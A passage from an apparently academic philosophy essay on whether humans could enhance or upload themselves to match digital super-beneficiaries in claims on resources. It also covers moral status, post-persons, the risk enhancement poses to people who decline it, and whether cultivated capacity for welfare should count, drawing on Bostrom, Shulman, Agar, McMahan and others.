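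When welfare grows almost in proportion to resources, competition for those resources is harsh. Under strict welfare maximisation, an upload that needed 10% more resources per subjective year than an equally happy, purpose-built digital mind would get nothing until an additional subjective year required the same resources for both.

Some moral views favor enhancing existing people over creating new super-beneficiaries. Jan Narveson's slogan is that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this person-affecting approach, nobody has a moral reason to create a new super-beneficiary, however wonderful its life would be. But running an upload faster gives more life to someone who already exists. Suppose a grant could either create a new digital mind and give it 1,000 good subjective years, or give 600 to a living person who has uploaded. Someone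 who wanted the greatest total would choose the new mind, while someone who cared only about existing people would choose the upload.

Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict version, since it implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder version, which gives existing people some extra weight, may have wider appeal. Under either version, the upload's advantage lasts only until the new mind exists, because that mind is then an existing person too and can benefit from speed in the same way.

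All of this assumes that a thousand subjective years contain about a thousand times as much welfare as one. Bostrom and Shulman accept this assumption and propose that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. Mogensen (2023) disagrees in *Welfare and felt duration*, arguing that no existing account of what felt length consists in makes it plausible that felt length affects how good or bad an experience is.

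Mogensen's summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, considers two explanations of why an event can feel longer. One is that conscious thoughts speed up relative to outside events. But faster thoughts don't seem to make a pain worse in themselves. The other is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and the event contains more of them. The only plausible reason Mogensen can see for the number of frames to matter is that, if there are gaps between bursts of pain, more frames could mean that pain fills more of the time. But then the pain would be worse because it lasts longer by the clock.

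Many people responded to Mogensen that if a computer simulates someone's experience, that person cannot tell whether the hardware is running quickly or slowly, so the speed should make no difference to how good the experience is. He replies that experiences can be indistinguishable and still differ in value. We can match every instant of a steady one-second pain with an instant of a steady two-second pain that feels exactly the same, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

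A commenter objected that raising a processor's clock speed only shortens the delay between steps. On this view, the delay matters no more than a period of unconsciousness, so a faster mind loses nothing from each experience and fits more experiences into a year. This objection seems strong for digital minds because computers work in steps.

Mogensen gives a 10% to 30% chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally, compared with the 70% Jason Schukraft had reported, and says his view is not very stable. He would also give fast digital minds significantly less weight. But his argument concerns pleasant and unpleasant sensations. An upload running a thousand times faster could still learn and achieve as much in a year as others could in a thousand years, which matters if knowledge and achievement are good in themselves. Even if only pleasure and suffering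 count, someone who maximised expected welfare and gave felt time a 10% chance of mattering would count a thousandfold speed-up as roughly a hundredfold gain.

Biological humans cannot speed up their minds. If Mogensen is right to doubt that speed matters as much to welfare as people assume, humans would need less enhancement to match digital super-beneficiaries.

### Changing a person without replacing them

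Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman deliberately leaves out cost, which Shulman and Bostrom see as one of the main obstacles. Brain surgery and extensive drug treatment may be infeasible or very expensive for some time, whereas designers can give a digital mind a happy temperament from the start.

Suppose a $10 million treatment makes a person exactly as good at turning resources into welfare as a digital mind that costs $10,000 to create. A welfare maximiser with $10 million to spend would rather create a thousand digital minds. But if the person has already paid for the treatment, their claim to the next dollar is as strong as that of any one of those minds. The cost objection therefore says more about whether others should pay for enhancement than about what an enhanced person can claim afterwards. (Unequal costs would also affect any race to enhance.)

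The more fundamental worry is whether the person would survive a radical change. Bostrom imagines a man, Joe Bloggs, who might envy Joseph Haydn's life. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals and personality, so he would no longer exist to enjoy that life. Bostrom thinks a person could survive becoming posthuman. He says the case for survival is strongest if the changes are gradual and freely chosen, add to old capacities without removing them, and leave people with their memories, their relationships and many of their basic desires. The changes should also fit the story the person tells about their own life.

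Some routes to superhuman welfare, such as longer health and added musical ability, would meet these conditions without much difficulty, but replacing a lifetime's ambitions with a wish about a red button would not. Bostrom also points out that a change can be bad for someone who survives it. For example, Bloggs may have promised his wife never to become posthuman, and keeping that promise may be among the things that matter most to him.

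The philosopher Nicholas Agar is the best-known critic of such transformations. He distinguished moderate from radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010), and he accepts only the moderate kind. According to *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021), moderate enhancement might give someone the abilities of a current elite athlete, while radical enhancement would take people far beyond Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or Jeanne Calment's 122-year lifespan.

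Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) summarizes Agar's main argument, which is that human relationships, art and culture are valuable from a human point of view, and we have no evidence that posthumans would share our values or care about any of them. Agar therefore argues that advocates of enhancement must show that the bad outcomes he describes can be avoided. Bostrom expects posthumans to keep some human pleasures, but Bronstein sides with Agar, observing that chimpanzees take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair and few humans do.

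Agar developed the personal side of the objection in his later book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) summarizes Agar's argument that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives so dull and irrelevant that they would lose their connection to those lives, in effect killing their past selves. Agar also worries about harm to people who remain unenhanced.

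If Agar is right, humans may accept only enhancements that are too small to bring them close to digital super-beneficiaries. In the earlier example, each being's share was proportional to the welfare it gained from a doubling of resources, so a human who came to gain twice as much would go from 0.1% of the budget to 0.2%.

Bostrom's best reply is that children already go through a transformation of this kind. An adult has much greater mental capacities than an infant and remembers nothing of being one, yet people don't consider growing up a misfortune. Under any standard of identity loose enough for a child to survive into adulthood, people should also survive other changes that are no more profound. The comparison is good, but its weakness is that an infant has few projects or settled values to lose, while an adult considering enhancement has many.

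Blackford takes seriously the fact that enhancement would change the values people later use to judge whether it was a good idea. Blackford thinks we can only decide by the values we have now, although these include some openness to change, which lets people choose new careers or become parents. Radical enhancement would require much more of that openness, so Blackford favours moving in increments.

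A reviewer of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* replies differently, arguing that computers have already extended human intellectual powers far beyond what was possible in the eighteenth century, and that someone who foresaw this then would hardly have been justified in condemning it. This argument is stronger for cognition than for welfare, because computers have greatly increased what people can work out but have not obviously changed how much joy a human brain can feel.

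Brennan proposes reaching radical enhancement through a long series of moderate steps. Each generation would move slightly beyond the last, so that nobody experienced a radical change in their own lifetime. Some enhancements would have to happen before birth or in early childhood, before a person has much of an identity to disrupt. Even if doubling someone's capacity for welfare counted as moderate, a thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or about 250 years at 25 years per generation.

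Brennan admits that people alive now would probably never benefit. Spreading the change over generations protects identity, but it gives up the advantage that uploads had on person-affecting views, because the super-beneficiaries would be people who do not exist yet. Greatly extending existing people's lives might avoid this dilemma. Someone with several healthy centuries ahead could change as slowly as Brennan's generations and still live long enough to benefit. Walter Glannon has argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and intentions do not extend that far. Bostrom replies that people can already conceive of projects lasting centuries, and that better memory would answer the rest of the objection.

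### Surviving as an upload

Only an upload could take the paths that depend on speed, copying or large amounts of added hardware. A human can therefore benefit from them only if humans can survive uploading.

Chalmers asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He is fairly confident that it would be conscious. He imagines tiny devices replacing the neurons in someone's brain one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it, which seems very unlikely. If it faded gradually, the person would go on insisting that nothing had changed while their experience dwindled. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that consciousness remains throughout. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological would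 disagree.

Chalmers is much less sure that an upload would be the same person as the original. Suppose a scan creates an upload, DigiDave, and leaves the biological Dave unharmed. The natural view is that the biological man is still Dave and keeps his possessions, while DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see why destroying the original would make him Dave. Someone who accepts this argument will regard destructive uploading as a form of death. Chalmers leans towards the optimistic view but says he would hesitate before undergoing the procedure. Bostrom and Shulman are more confident, and compare uploading to regaining consciousness after a coma.

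If the pessimists are right that an upload is a different person from the original, a human who uploads to gain a stronger claim has created another digital claimant. A non-destructive scan leaves the biological person as hard to satisfy as before, and a destructive scan kills them before they can benefit.

If the optimists are right, uploading could make later changes safer, because an upload could have a safeguard that a biological human could not. Bostrom and Shulman worry that people may change their own motives in ways they would have rejected beforehand, and then no longer want to reverse the change. They suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could examine a later modification and approve or veto it.

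### One enhanced human among many minds

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* emphasises that digital minds could still outweigh humans as a group even if each human matched a digital mind individually, so enhancement would not necessarily preserve humanity's share of resources.

Suppose 8 billion humans share a budget with 8 trillion digital minds, and welfare maximisation gives each individual a share proportional to how much they gain from a doubling of resources. If every digital mind gains a thousand times as much as an unenhanced human, all the humans together get about 0.0001% of the budget. If enhancement then lets every human gain as much as a digital mind, the human share rises a thousandfold to about 0.1%, leaving 99.9% for the digital minds.

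Experts seem to expect digital welfare to come more from large numbers of minds than from individual minds with extreme capacities for welfare, at least at first. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and forecasters, in February and March 2025. Respondents estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1% and the most common answer was zero.

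Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. To count, a mind needed subjective experience and at least roughly human capacity. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

The sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years, or that companies would have much reason to, since many smaller systems might be cheaper and more productive. Some thought welfare would grow more slowly than computing power. Others doubted that it makes sense to say one mind has a thousand times another's capacity.

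On the other side, participants saw no clear upper limit on digital welfare and noted that fast hardware could multiply even ordinary experiences. Some thought humans might already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects, and that utilitarians might build extreme minds on purpose. Another argument was that the outcome would be all or nothing, because even a few such minds could account for most of the total. If so, 7.5% is best read as a compromise between a future with almost no super-beneficiaries and one that they dominate, rather than as a description of any likely future.

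The question was about how much welfare a mind can have, not how efficiently it uses resources. A mind with 1,000 times human capacity would count even if it needed 10,000 times as many resources to run, while a mind with ordinary human capacity would not count however few it needed. The low median therefore doesn't show that the experts expected humans to remain competitive. Under the same assumptions, their median estimate was that digital minds would collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

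## The case that enhancement endangers people who stay as they are

Humans who raise their capacity for welfare may win resources back from digital minds, but they could also take some from other humans. Some people will refuse enhancement on principle, and others will be too poor, too old or too ill to get it. A rule that gives more resources to whoever can gain more welfare from them could leave all these people with less as others enhance themselves. Several philosophers have worried about a worse outcome, in which unenhanced people lose part of their moral protection against being killed or used.

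These are separate dangers. A rough formula for the strength of someone's claim to a good is

claim = moral status × strength of interest

The strength of someone's interest in a good is how much it would benefit them, and their moral status is how much each unit of that benefit counts. Super-beneficiaries can have unusually strong interests in resources, while super-patients have higher moral status. Philosophers who write about enhancement usually discuss post-persons, beings (perhaps enhanced humans) with higher moral status than ordinary people. Multiplying strength of interest by moral status leaves something out, because status also affects when others may kill or use someone, and many philosophers deny that multiplication can determine this.

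### Agar's argument against creating post-persons

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013), Agar is mainly concerned with the people enhancement would leave behind. He argues that post-persons are possible and that it would be wrong to create them or even take a moderate risk of doing so.

Agar argues that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible. He starts from levels of status that many philosophers already recognise. Rocks don't matter in their own right, sheep and toads matter somewhat, and persons matter more. A sheep given a human's mental powers would move up to the third level. Agar then claims that practical reasoning, the ability to weigh reasons and act on them, can improve without limit. Someone could in principle know all the English there is to know, but reasoning is more like mathematics, where there is always more to learn. Since the narrow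 range of minds we have met includes three levels, he thinks the endless range above us probably includes at least one more. He admits that this is a small sample, but points out that people searching for extraterrestrial intelligence generalise from a single inhabited planet.

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) says most of us would allow the killing of one innocent person if nothing else could save enough others, and he supposes for the sake of argument that "enough" means about a thousand. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. It might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons, while killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 2,000 ordinary people.

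But these numbers don't establish that supra-persons would have higher status. McMahan also supposes that they would live longer than us and have a substantially greater capacity for well-being. Each would therefore lose more by dying, which could explain the difference even if everyone's status were equal.

Agar calls such cases supreme emergencies and accepts that they may be rare. He is more afraid of supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would produce a large benefit rather than prevent a disaster. Doctors may not perform lethal experiments on a person, however much they would learn, but they do perform them on rhesus monkeys. Agar considers two explanations for why persons are protected from such sacrifices. One is that persons are capable of practical reason, in which case they would stay protected after post-persons arrived. The other is that nobody has a higher status than persons,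 in which case the arrival of post-persons would end the protection. He favours the second, since people already feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys for the benefit of humans.

This looks like the weakest step in the argument. Carrots and monkeys rank below the beings who benefit from their sacrifice, but they also lack the kind of practical reason that persons have, so both explanations fit these cases equally well. To distinguish the explanations, we would need a being that has this capacity and still ranks below another, and no one has encountered one.

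Agar also doubts that post-persons would make up for the harm by sharing their discoveries. Monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, yet doctors would not put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for an expensive new therapy. In the same way, he expects post-persons to help ordinary people only after meeting all their own needs.

Agar assumes throughout that post-persons would behave perfectly. They would sacrifice ordinary people only when morality allowed it, so the victims would have no complaint against the post-persons, but they would have one against whoever decided to create them. He argues that nobody is obliged to create post-persons, and that we can avoid having to serve these "morally needy" beings by not making any. He compares this to climate change, where very bad results don't have to be certain to justify cutting emissions.

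### Whether anyone can rank above a person

Agar was responding to the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who had argued that personhood is a threshold with no higher status above it. In Buchanan's view, anyone who can reason practically and take part in holding themselves and others to account is a person, and all persons have the same status, however well they do these things. Some people already reason far better than others without having a higher status, so a being who reasoned better still would presumably be an enhanced person with the same status as everyone else.

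The equality we see among humans is compatible with two kinds of threshold, though. No improvement beyond what Agar calls a strong threshold ever changes a being's status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't change it, but a very large one might. A language school may put students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, all humans may similarly share one status, while greatly enhanced beings could have a higher one.

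Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, adds an argument from philosopher Stan Husi that strong thresholds are implausibly lopsided. Someone just above the threshold would lose an enormous amount of status by becoming slightly less rational, but would gain none by becoming vastly more rational. This asymmetry is odd but not unique, since people gain a vote when they reach voting age but no additional votes as they get older.

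McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely augmenting our existing capacities would not raise our status. But he thinks enhancement could also produce new capacities, much as gradual development seems to have given us capacities that differ in kind from those of our animal ancestors. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a related suggestion in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. Sea turtles may deserve some consideration because they feel pleasure and pain, but less than humans because they cannot think about ethical norms. Some further property that we cannot even conceive of might similarly raise a being above us. If moral standing depends on several properties, there is no obvious reason to believe that humans have them all.

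Buchanan took our inability to describe this higher threshold as evidence against it. Agar (2013) replies in *Still afraid of needy post-persons* that we should expect this inability. If mice understood practical reasons well enough to see why persons outrank them, they would be persons themselves. Agar accepts that our ignorance is equally compatible with post-persons being impossible, so he relies on the progression from rocks to animals to persons to argue that post-persons are probably possible.

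Agar also thinks that we should defer to much cleverer beings about moral status. It still seems absurd to him that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. In a commentary on the original paper, David Wasserman questioned whether we would have good reason to defer and whether cognitively enhanced beings would be likely to conclude that they outranked us. The comparison with mathematics seems strained. A patient teacher can take most people through a proof that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but on Agar's own account post-persons, who would also be judging their own case, could not make us properly understand why they counted for more.

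In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) finds post-persons much easier to conceive of than Agar does. If status depends on the ability to reason with others, it depends on what the participants count as reasoning, and that depends partly on what they take for granted. Adults already deny children full standing as participants, although children can reason to some extent. Creatures who lived for 100,000 years might similarly deny us full standing because they think we cannot sustain a thought long enough to reason effectively.

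Sparrow thinks a new threshold is even easier to imagine if status depends on interests, because telepathy or pleasures beyond our imagination would give post-persons interests that we lack. But this second argument confuses the two factors in the formula, the strength of an interest and the moral status of whoever has it. Someone capable of unimaginable pleasure would have a very strong interest in whatever produced it. It wouldn't follow that their toothache mattered more than an equally bad one in anyone else.

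### Equal status and stronger interests

The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively proposes that we give up levels of status. On his interests model, all beings that can feel have equal moral status, and some should get more than others only because they have more at stake. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can carry only four, the dog should go overboard. DeGrazia can explain this by saying that a person would lose more by dying, without giving the person a higher status.

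Under both the interests model and Buchanan's threshold, nobody could ever outrank people who don't enhance themselves, but those people could still lose out when resources are allocated. Both views fix only status, the first factor in the formula, and let the second, the size of the benefit, grow. For example, a single dose of a drug might give an ordinary patient ten more good years or an enhanced patient a hundred. If the two patients have equal status and each good year counts the same, the enhanced patient's claim is ten times as strong. The ordinary patient goes without, just as they would if the drug offered both patients ten years and the enhanced patient had ten times their status.

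Enhancement can also make unenhanced people lose money, even if nobody's moral status changes. Suppose a town of 100 people shares $1.1 million a year with one digital mind, and each share is proportional to how much its recipient gains from a doubling of resources. If the digital mind gains 1,000 times as much as a person, it gets $1 million and each person gets $1,000. If half the townspeople then enhance themselves to gain 10 times as much as before from a doubling, each of them gets about $7,100, while each of their neighbours drops to about $710. About 95% of the enhanced people's extra money comes from the digital mind, and the rest comes from neighbours who already had very little.

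Whether enhancement endangers people who stay as they are depends on the rule for distributing resources. Under equality of welfare, people who become more efficient at turning resources into welfare free up resources for everyone else, who gain a little. The danger is greatest under welfare maximisation if enhancement increases the welfare that enhanced people gain from an extra dollar.

Higher status would still be a more general threat than stronger interests, because it would apply in every dispute. An enhanced person with a strong interest in music would have a strong claim to a concert ticket but no special claim to a headache pill. A post-person would have priority for both, other things being equal. On the view that persons have rights, a strong interest in someone's kidney also does not make it permissible to take it. For a strict utilitarian, however, strong enough interests could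 justify imposing sacrifices on others as well as claiming a larger share of resources.

Schwitzgebel notes that people who feel more joy and suffering than others do not normally get more moral consideration than people with an even temperament. This suggests that a modest enhancement might add very little to the weight a person's interests receive. But he allows that beings with enough of a morally relevant capacity might deserve greater weight in practice despite having equal formal status, as utilitarians put humans before mice because humans can have richer experiences.

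Gray argues that radical enhancement would lower a being's moral status. On this view, status depends on vulnerability, and much of our vulnerability comes from having little control over our mental states. Scientists can already use light to stimulate specific neurons in mice. Gray imagines enhanced people with optical fibres throughout their brains, who could choose a calm or cheerful setting on a smartwatch and turn down their pain. Because they would be less vulnerable than us, they would have lower moral status, even if their inner lives were more valuable.

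It seems more natural to say that these people would have weaker interests in certain things than to say that they would matter less. Someone who can switch off a headache doesn't need the last headache pill. But they might still lose a great deal by dying, so the control Gray describes would weaken some of their claims but not others.

### Whether the harm is compensated or outweighed

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but rejects the conclusion that creating them would be wrong. He calls the harm to ordinary people a "meta-harm" because it consists in harming them becoming permissible in more situations. Compensating them would mean giving them enough other benefits to leave them no worse off overall.

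Agar concluded from how humans treat animals that post-persons would not provide such compensation. But humans often treat animals wrongly, whereas his imagined post-persons never mistreat anybody. Douglas points out that the proper comparison is with a world where humans treated animals only in morally justified ways. If morality requires generous compensation for the animals we harm, animals in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed.

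One could rescue the comparison by dropping the assumption that post-persons would behave well, as Sparrow recommends. He thinks the important question is whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice our interests, not whether they would be justified in doing so. Humans abuse animals terribly, and they exploit some primates that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do. The fear that post-persons might treat us the same way is reasonable, but it is no longer Agar's argument, because it doesn't depend on their moral status. We would have just as much reason to fear a very intelligent tyrant with the same status as us.

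Even if enhancement harmed unenhanced people without compensating them, the good lives of post-persons might outweigh that harm. Douglas asks us to imagine a world with all of today's animals but no persons, and a god-like observer who must decide whether to add some. Persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of them would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that the observer would do wrong by creating them, and the lives of post-persons could be better still.

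The example is persuasive, but its observer is neither an animal nor a person and has nothing to lose. Ordinary people deciding whether to create post-persons would be in the animals' position. They may also have rights that animals lack, and on many views one person's good life cannot make up for harm to another. If excellent new lives can outweigh almost any harm to existing people, it is hard to object to sacrificing people's interests to Nozick's utility monster.

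Wasserman asked whether creating post-persons would be wrong merely because it is wrong to create beings whose needs are so expensive to meet. That principle seems too strong if applied generally. Couples sometimes have a child knowing that it will need expensive care for life, and few people think they wrong the taxpayers who help pay for it. Agar could answer that such a child has the same claim to resources as everyone else, whereas a post-person would take priority. But this answer requires post-persons to have higher status or much stronger interests, not just expensive needs.

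### The pressure on people who decline

Douglas thinks the case for creating post-persons is stronger if they are existing people who have enhanced themselves. If they remain the same individuals, they benefit directly, because it is permissible to sacrifice them in fewer circumstances than before. Agar considered only the people who remain unenhanced.

In McMahan's example, saving 1,000 ordinary people would justify killing one ordinary person. If someone becomes a supra-person, the number needed to justify killing them may rise to 2,000. But saving just 900 supra-persons would justify killing a neighbour who stays the same, so the neighbour is put at risk by a change they never agreed to. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, calls this the inequality of immunity problem and suggests thinking of it as a zero-sum game. He draws on another paper by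 Douglas, which describes moral status as a positional good, meaning its value depends on how much of it others have.

If status works this way, every person who enhances gives the rest a reason to follow, even if nobody forces them. The first people offered the treatment can decide whether they want a different kind of mind, but later ones must also consider what will happen to them if they refuse. Stronger interests can create similar pressure even if status doesn't change. In the town with the $1.1 million budget, the last unenhanced person would receive about $550 a year.

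Supreme emergencies alone would create little pressure, since almost nobody is ever in one. The pressure would be much greater if Agar is right about supreme opportunities, or if hospitals and governments allocate everyday goods according to how much each person can benefit.

Enhancement could also exclude unenhanced people from ordinary life. As Gray explains, Buchanan's main worry was that enhanced people might cooperate in ways that others could not follow, even if everyone had equal status. People who want to play bridge may reasonably leave out those who can play only Go Fish, a simple children's game. Enhanced citizens might likewise exclude others from important parts of civic life, or make decisions on their behalf for their own good. Moral enhancement, meaning treatments that make people behave better, could also disadvantage those who declined it. *Moral enhancement and those left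 behind* argues that its widespread use would raise the standards for praise and blame, making it much harder for unenhanced people to do anything praiseworthy or to avoid blame.

People already face some pressure to adopt new technologies. Someone who refuses to use a computer today gives up many jobs, but keeps the same right to a hospital bed and the same vote as everyone else. If those entitlements depended on moral status or capacity for welfare, refusing enhancement could weaken them too, and the choice would be free only in the sense that nobody was physically forced to enhance.

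Terrill suggests that ordinary people could protect themselves by strengthening the moral protections for beings of lower status now, before they become such beings themselves. This would be good for animals. But one of the principles he relies on, from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, forbids killing or hurting sentient beings unless there is no other feasible way to further the goals of beings with stronger moral status. That exception is wide enough to allow the medical experiments that Agar fears.

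Agar would avoid any degree of cognitive enhancement that risked raising people's moral status. This would spare people from having to choose between changing and losing protection, but it would also deny the protection to those who wanted it. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) argues that harm gives us stronger reasons against enhancement than the ones critics usually offer, though these reasons are not obviously decisive. They would be weaker if digital minds that outranked humans already existed, because those minds would already have ended any immunity that came from having the highest status. A human who became a post-person would then be regaining a protection that their neighbours had already lost. Agar's argument, if sound, applies first to the people who build such minds.

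## The view that capacity counts whatever its origin

Cultivated capacity is capacity for welfare that someone raised on purpose, in themselves or in a being they made. Welfare maximisers count it like any other capacity. On their view, an hour of joy is worth the same whether the person feeling it owes it to genes, a designer's choices or a treatment they paid for. If the next dollar would produce more welfare in the treated person, that person should get it.

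The utilitarian idea that everybody can count equally without receiving the same is old. Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* discusses a manuscript from around the start of the French Revolution in which Jeremy Bentham imagined a benevolent superior being with no favourites. This being would value equal amounts of happiness equally, whoever had them, and greater happiness more, in proportion to its size. John Stuart Mill made the same qualification when he wrote that one person's happiness, "supposed equal in degree", must count for exactly as much as another's.

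In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth considered how to divide resources among people who differ in their capacity for happiness. He defined one person's capacity as greater than another's if they get more pleasure from any given amount of resources and also more from any given increase. He imagined giving everyone the minimum that brings them up to zero happiness, then handing out the rest in small portions, each to whoever would gain most from it. Because each extra portion adds less pleasure than the one before, people of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means".

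Edgeworth noticed that a person could meet one half of his definition without meeting the other, and thought the second half mattered more for distribution. He also thought that in a famine even people of unequal capacity should share equally, because no surplus of refined pleasure makes up for extreme want.

Edgeworth knew of William Thompson's earlier objection that differences in capacity are artificial because they come from education. He thought heredity largely answered this, but his second reply matters more here. Even if education produced all the differences, equal shares would follow only if education itself had diminishing returns. If it didn't, the greatest total welfare might come from educating a few people intensively and then giving them more of everything else. A capacity therefore still supports a claim to resources when its origin is artificial, though we then have to ask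 whose capacity to cultivate.

### What ignoring cultivated capacity costs

Suppose a city has one grant to give. Vera would gain 12 units of welfare from it. Tom would once have gained 10, but after a treatment he would now gain 30. The treatment reduced his welfare by 5 units through discomfort and lost time. An official who ignores cultivated capacity treats Tom as if he would still gain 10 and gives the grant to Vera, so it produces 12 units instead of 30. The 5 units Tom lost don't affect this comparison, because he has lost them whoever gets the grant.

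"Waste" may be too strong a word for the missing 18 units, since Vera does get her 12. If she is much worse off than Tom, the priority view might favour her anyway. But if a third applicant, Una, was born with the capacity Tom acquired and is otherwise just like him, the official would choose Una over Vera and Vera over Tom. The grant would do as much for Tom as for Una, so anyone who defends that ranking needs a reason other than how much good the money does.

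### Three children and a flute

People often accept cultivated ability as a reason for giving someone something. In *The idea of justice*, Sen describes three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys, and Carla spent months making it. Nobody is born able to play the flute, so Anne's claim rests on a capacity that somebody cultivated, and it would hardly weaken if we learned that she had practised hard.

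Sen thinks that an economic egalitarian would favour Bob and a libertarian would favour Carla, while a utilitarian who cares about pleasure may have the hardest choice. Anne would probably enjoy the flute most, but Bob has so little that he might gain more from it. The utilitarian also has a reason to let Carla keep it, because this would encourage people to make things, whereas the libertarian thinks she has a right to it whether or not it encourages anyone.

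Sen uses the example to show that impartial principles can conflict without any of them clearly outweighing the others. It therefore supports only the conclusion that cultivated ability is one serious ground for a claim, not that ability outweighs need.

The case for need may also be stronger than it first looks, because Bob could learn to play. Anne would make better use of the flute this week, but Bob might after a year of lessons. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou considers the argument that rich people get more satisfaction from a thousand pounds because of their upbringing and training. He replies that a lasting rise in income would develop the same capacities in the poor, especially once a new generation had grown up with it. A maximiser who looks only at present capacity will therefore miss some of the welfare a transfer can produce.

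Edgeworth had started from much the same moral view as Pigou but reached the opposite policy. He thought the people highest in the "order of evolution" would respond best to education and so should advance most, though he offered little evidence for ranking people in this way. The two disagreed mostly about the facts of who gains most when a society pays to develop people's capacities.

Pigou's reply helps unenhanced humans only if they can catch up. He conceded that if the rich were a separate race, inherently able to get more satisfaction from any given income, the case for transfers to the poor would be seriously doubtful. Humans who could not enhance themselves would be in roughly the position of the poor in that example, with digital super-beneficiaries as the rich.

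People who enhance themselves have only a weak claim to be like Carla on the grounds that they worked for their capacity. Carla made the flute in dispute, whereas Anne only made herself a flautist. Working on yourself may give you a right to keep the result, for instance against someone who wants to reverse your treatment, but it doesn't obviously give you a right to other people's flutes.

Many everyday rewards for ability are poor evidence for the maximiser's view. A hospital gives a skilled surgeon an operating theatre for the sake of the patients, and an orchestra lends a good player a fine violin largely for the sake of the audience. Neither tries to find out who would enjoy the thing most. Anne's case is better evidence because her own pleasure is part of her claim, but some of its appeal may come from the thought that flutes are for playing. Suppose she can't play and has taken a pill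 that makes holding a flute delightful. I suspect most people would find her claim much weaker, even if her pleasure is just as great. A maximiser has to say that they are mistaken, or that they are responding to some good in music besides pleasure.

### Capacity that its owner did not choose

Children provide a stronger argument. Suppose parents select an embryo so that their daughter will get three times the usual welfare from music. If a school ignores cultivated capacity when it allocates music lessons, it will treat her worse than a classmate who has the same capacity by chance, because of a decision her parents made before she existed. The same applies to a digital mind whose designers gave it a great capacity for joy.

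Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defend a related idea, the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination (ontogeny is how a being comes to exist). It holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and "differ only in how they came into existence". Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, had already proposed that deliberate design does not change a being's status.

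The argument for the principle starts from human cases. People once thought that bloodline or caste affected a person's moral status, but most now reject this. Few think that in vitro fertilisation, the selection of sperm or eggs, or a mother's planned diet lowers the status of the resulting child. Even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend this reasoning to artificial minds, though they allow that origins can matter indirectly. A procedure that caused a fetus to develop without a brain would affect the child's status, but only because the child would have no mind. A child with the same condition from natural causes would have the same status.

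The principle supports the maximiser's view less than it seems to, because it concerns only moral status, and beings of equal status can still have claims of different strength. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that parents have special duties to their own child that they would not have to an identical child, and that the creators of an artificial mind may have similar duties. A person could therefore accept the principle and still hold that deliberately acquired capacity creates a weaker claim. The maximiser needs a further premise to get from equal status to equal claims, namely that equal benefits to beings of equal status always count equally, which the critics deny.

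The second limitation is that the principle covers only how beings come into existence. Tom came into existence in the ordinary way and had his treatment as an adult. One could widen the principle to cover how beings acquire their capacities, but the human cases would support that version much less well, because babies have no say in how they are conceived, whereas Tom chose his treatment.

Copies and later selves fall between a child and Tom. If an upload triples her capacity and then copies herself, the copy remembers choosing the treatment but did not exist at the time. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that when agents can change in such ways, comparing their welfare requires either a fixed rule about identity and status or an institution that decides who counts as the same agent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities, much as the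 law holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did. Under that approach, neither the copy nor a woman of eighty who had the treatment at twenty could easily deny responsibility for the choice.

The argument from unchosen capacity works best for children and newly designed minds, and worst for adults who enhance themselves. A welfare maximiser would treat an enhanced human and a digital mind alike, but a rule that discounted only chosen capacity would put humans who hope to compete at a disadvantage, because it would discount their capacity and count the digital mind's in full.

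A strong claim may also be a claim on only some people. In his 2001 paper, Bostrom proposes that those who create new beings have a responsibility to provide fairly for them. Perhaps the designers of a super-beneficiary should meet its needs themselves, which would protect everyone else for as long as the designers could pay.

### Enhancing for the reward

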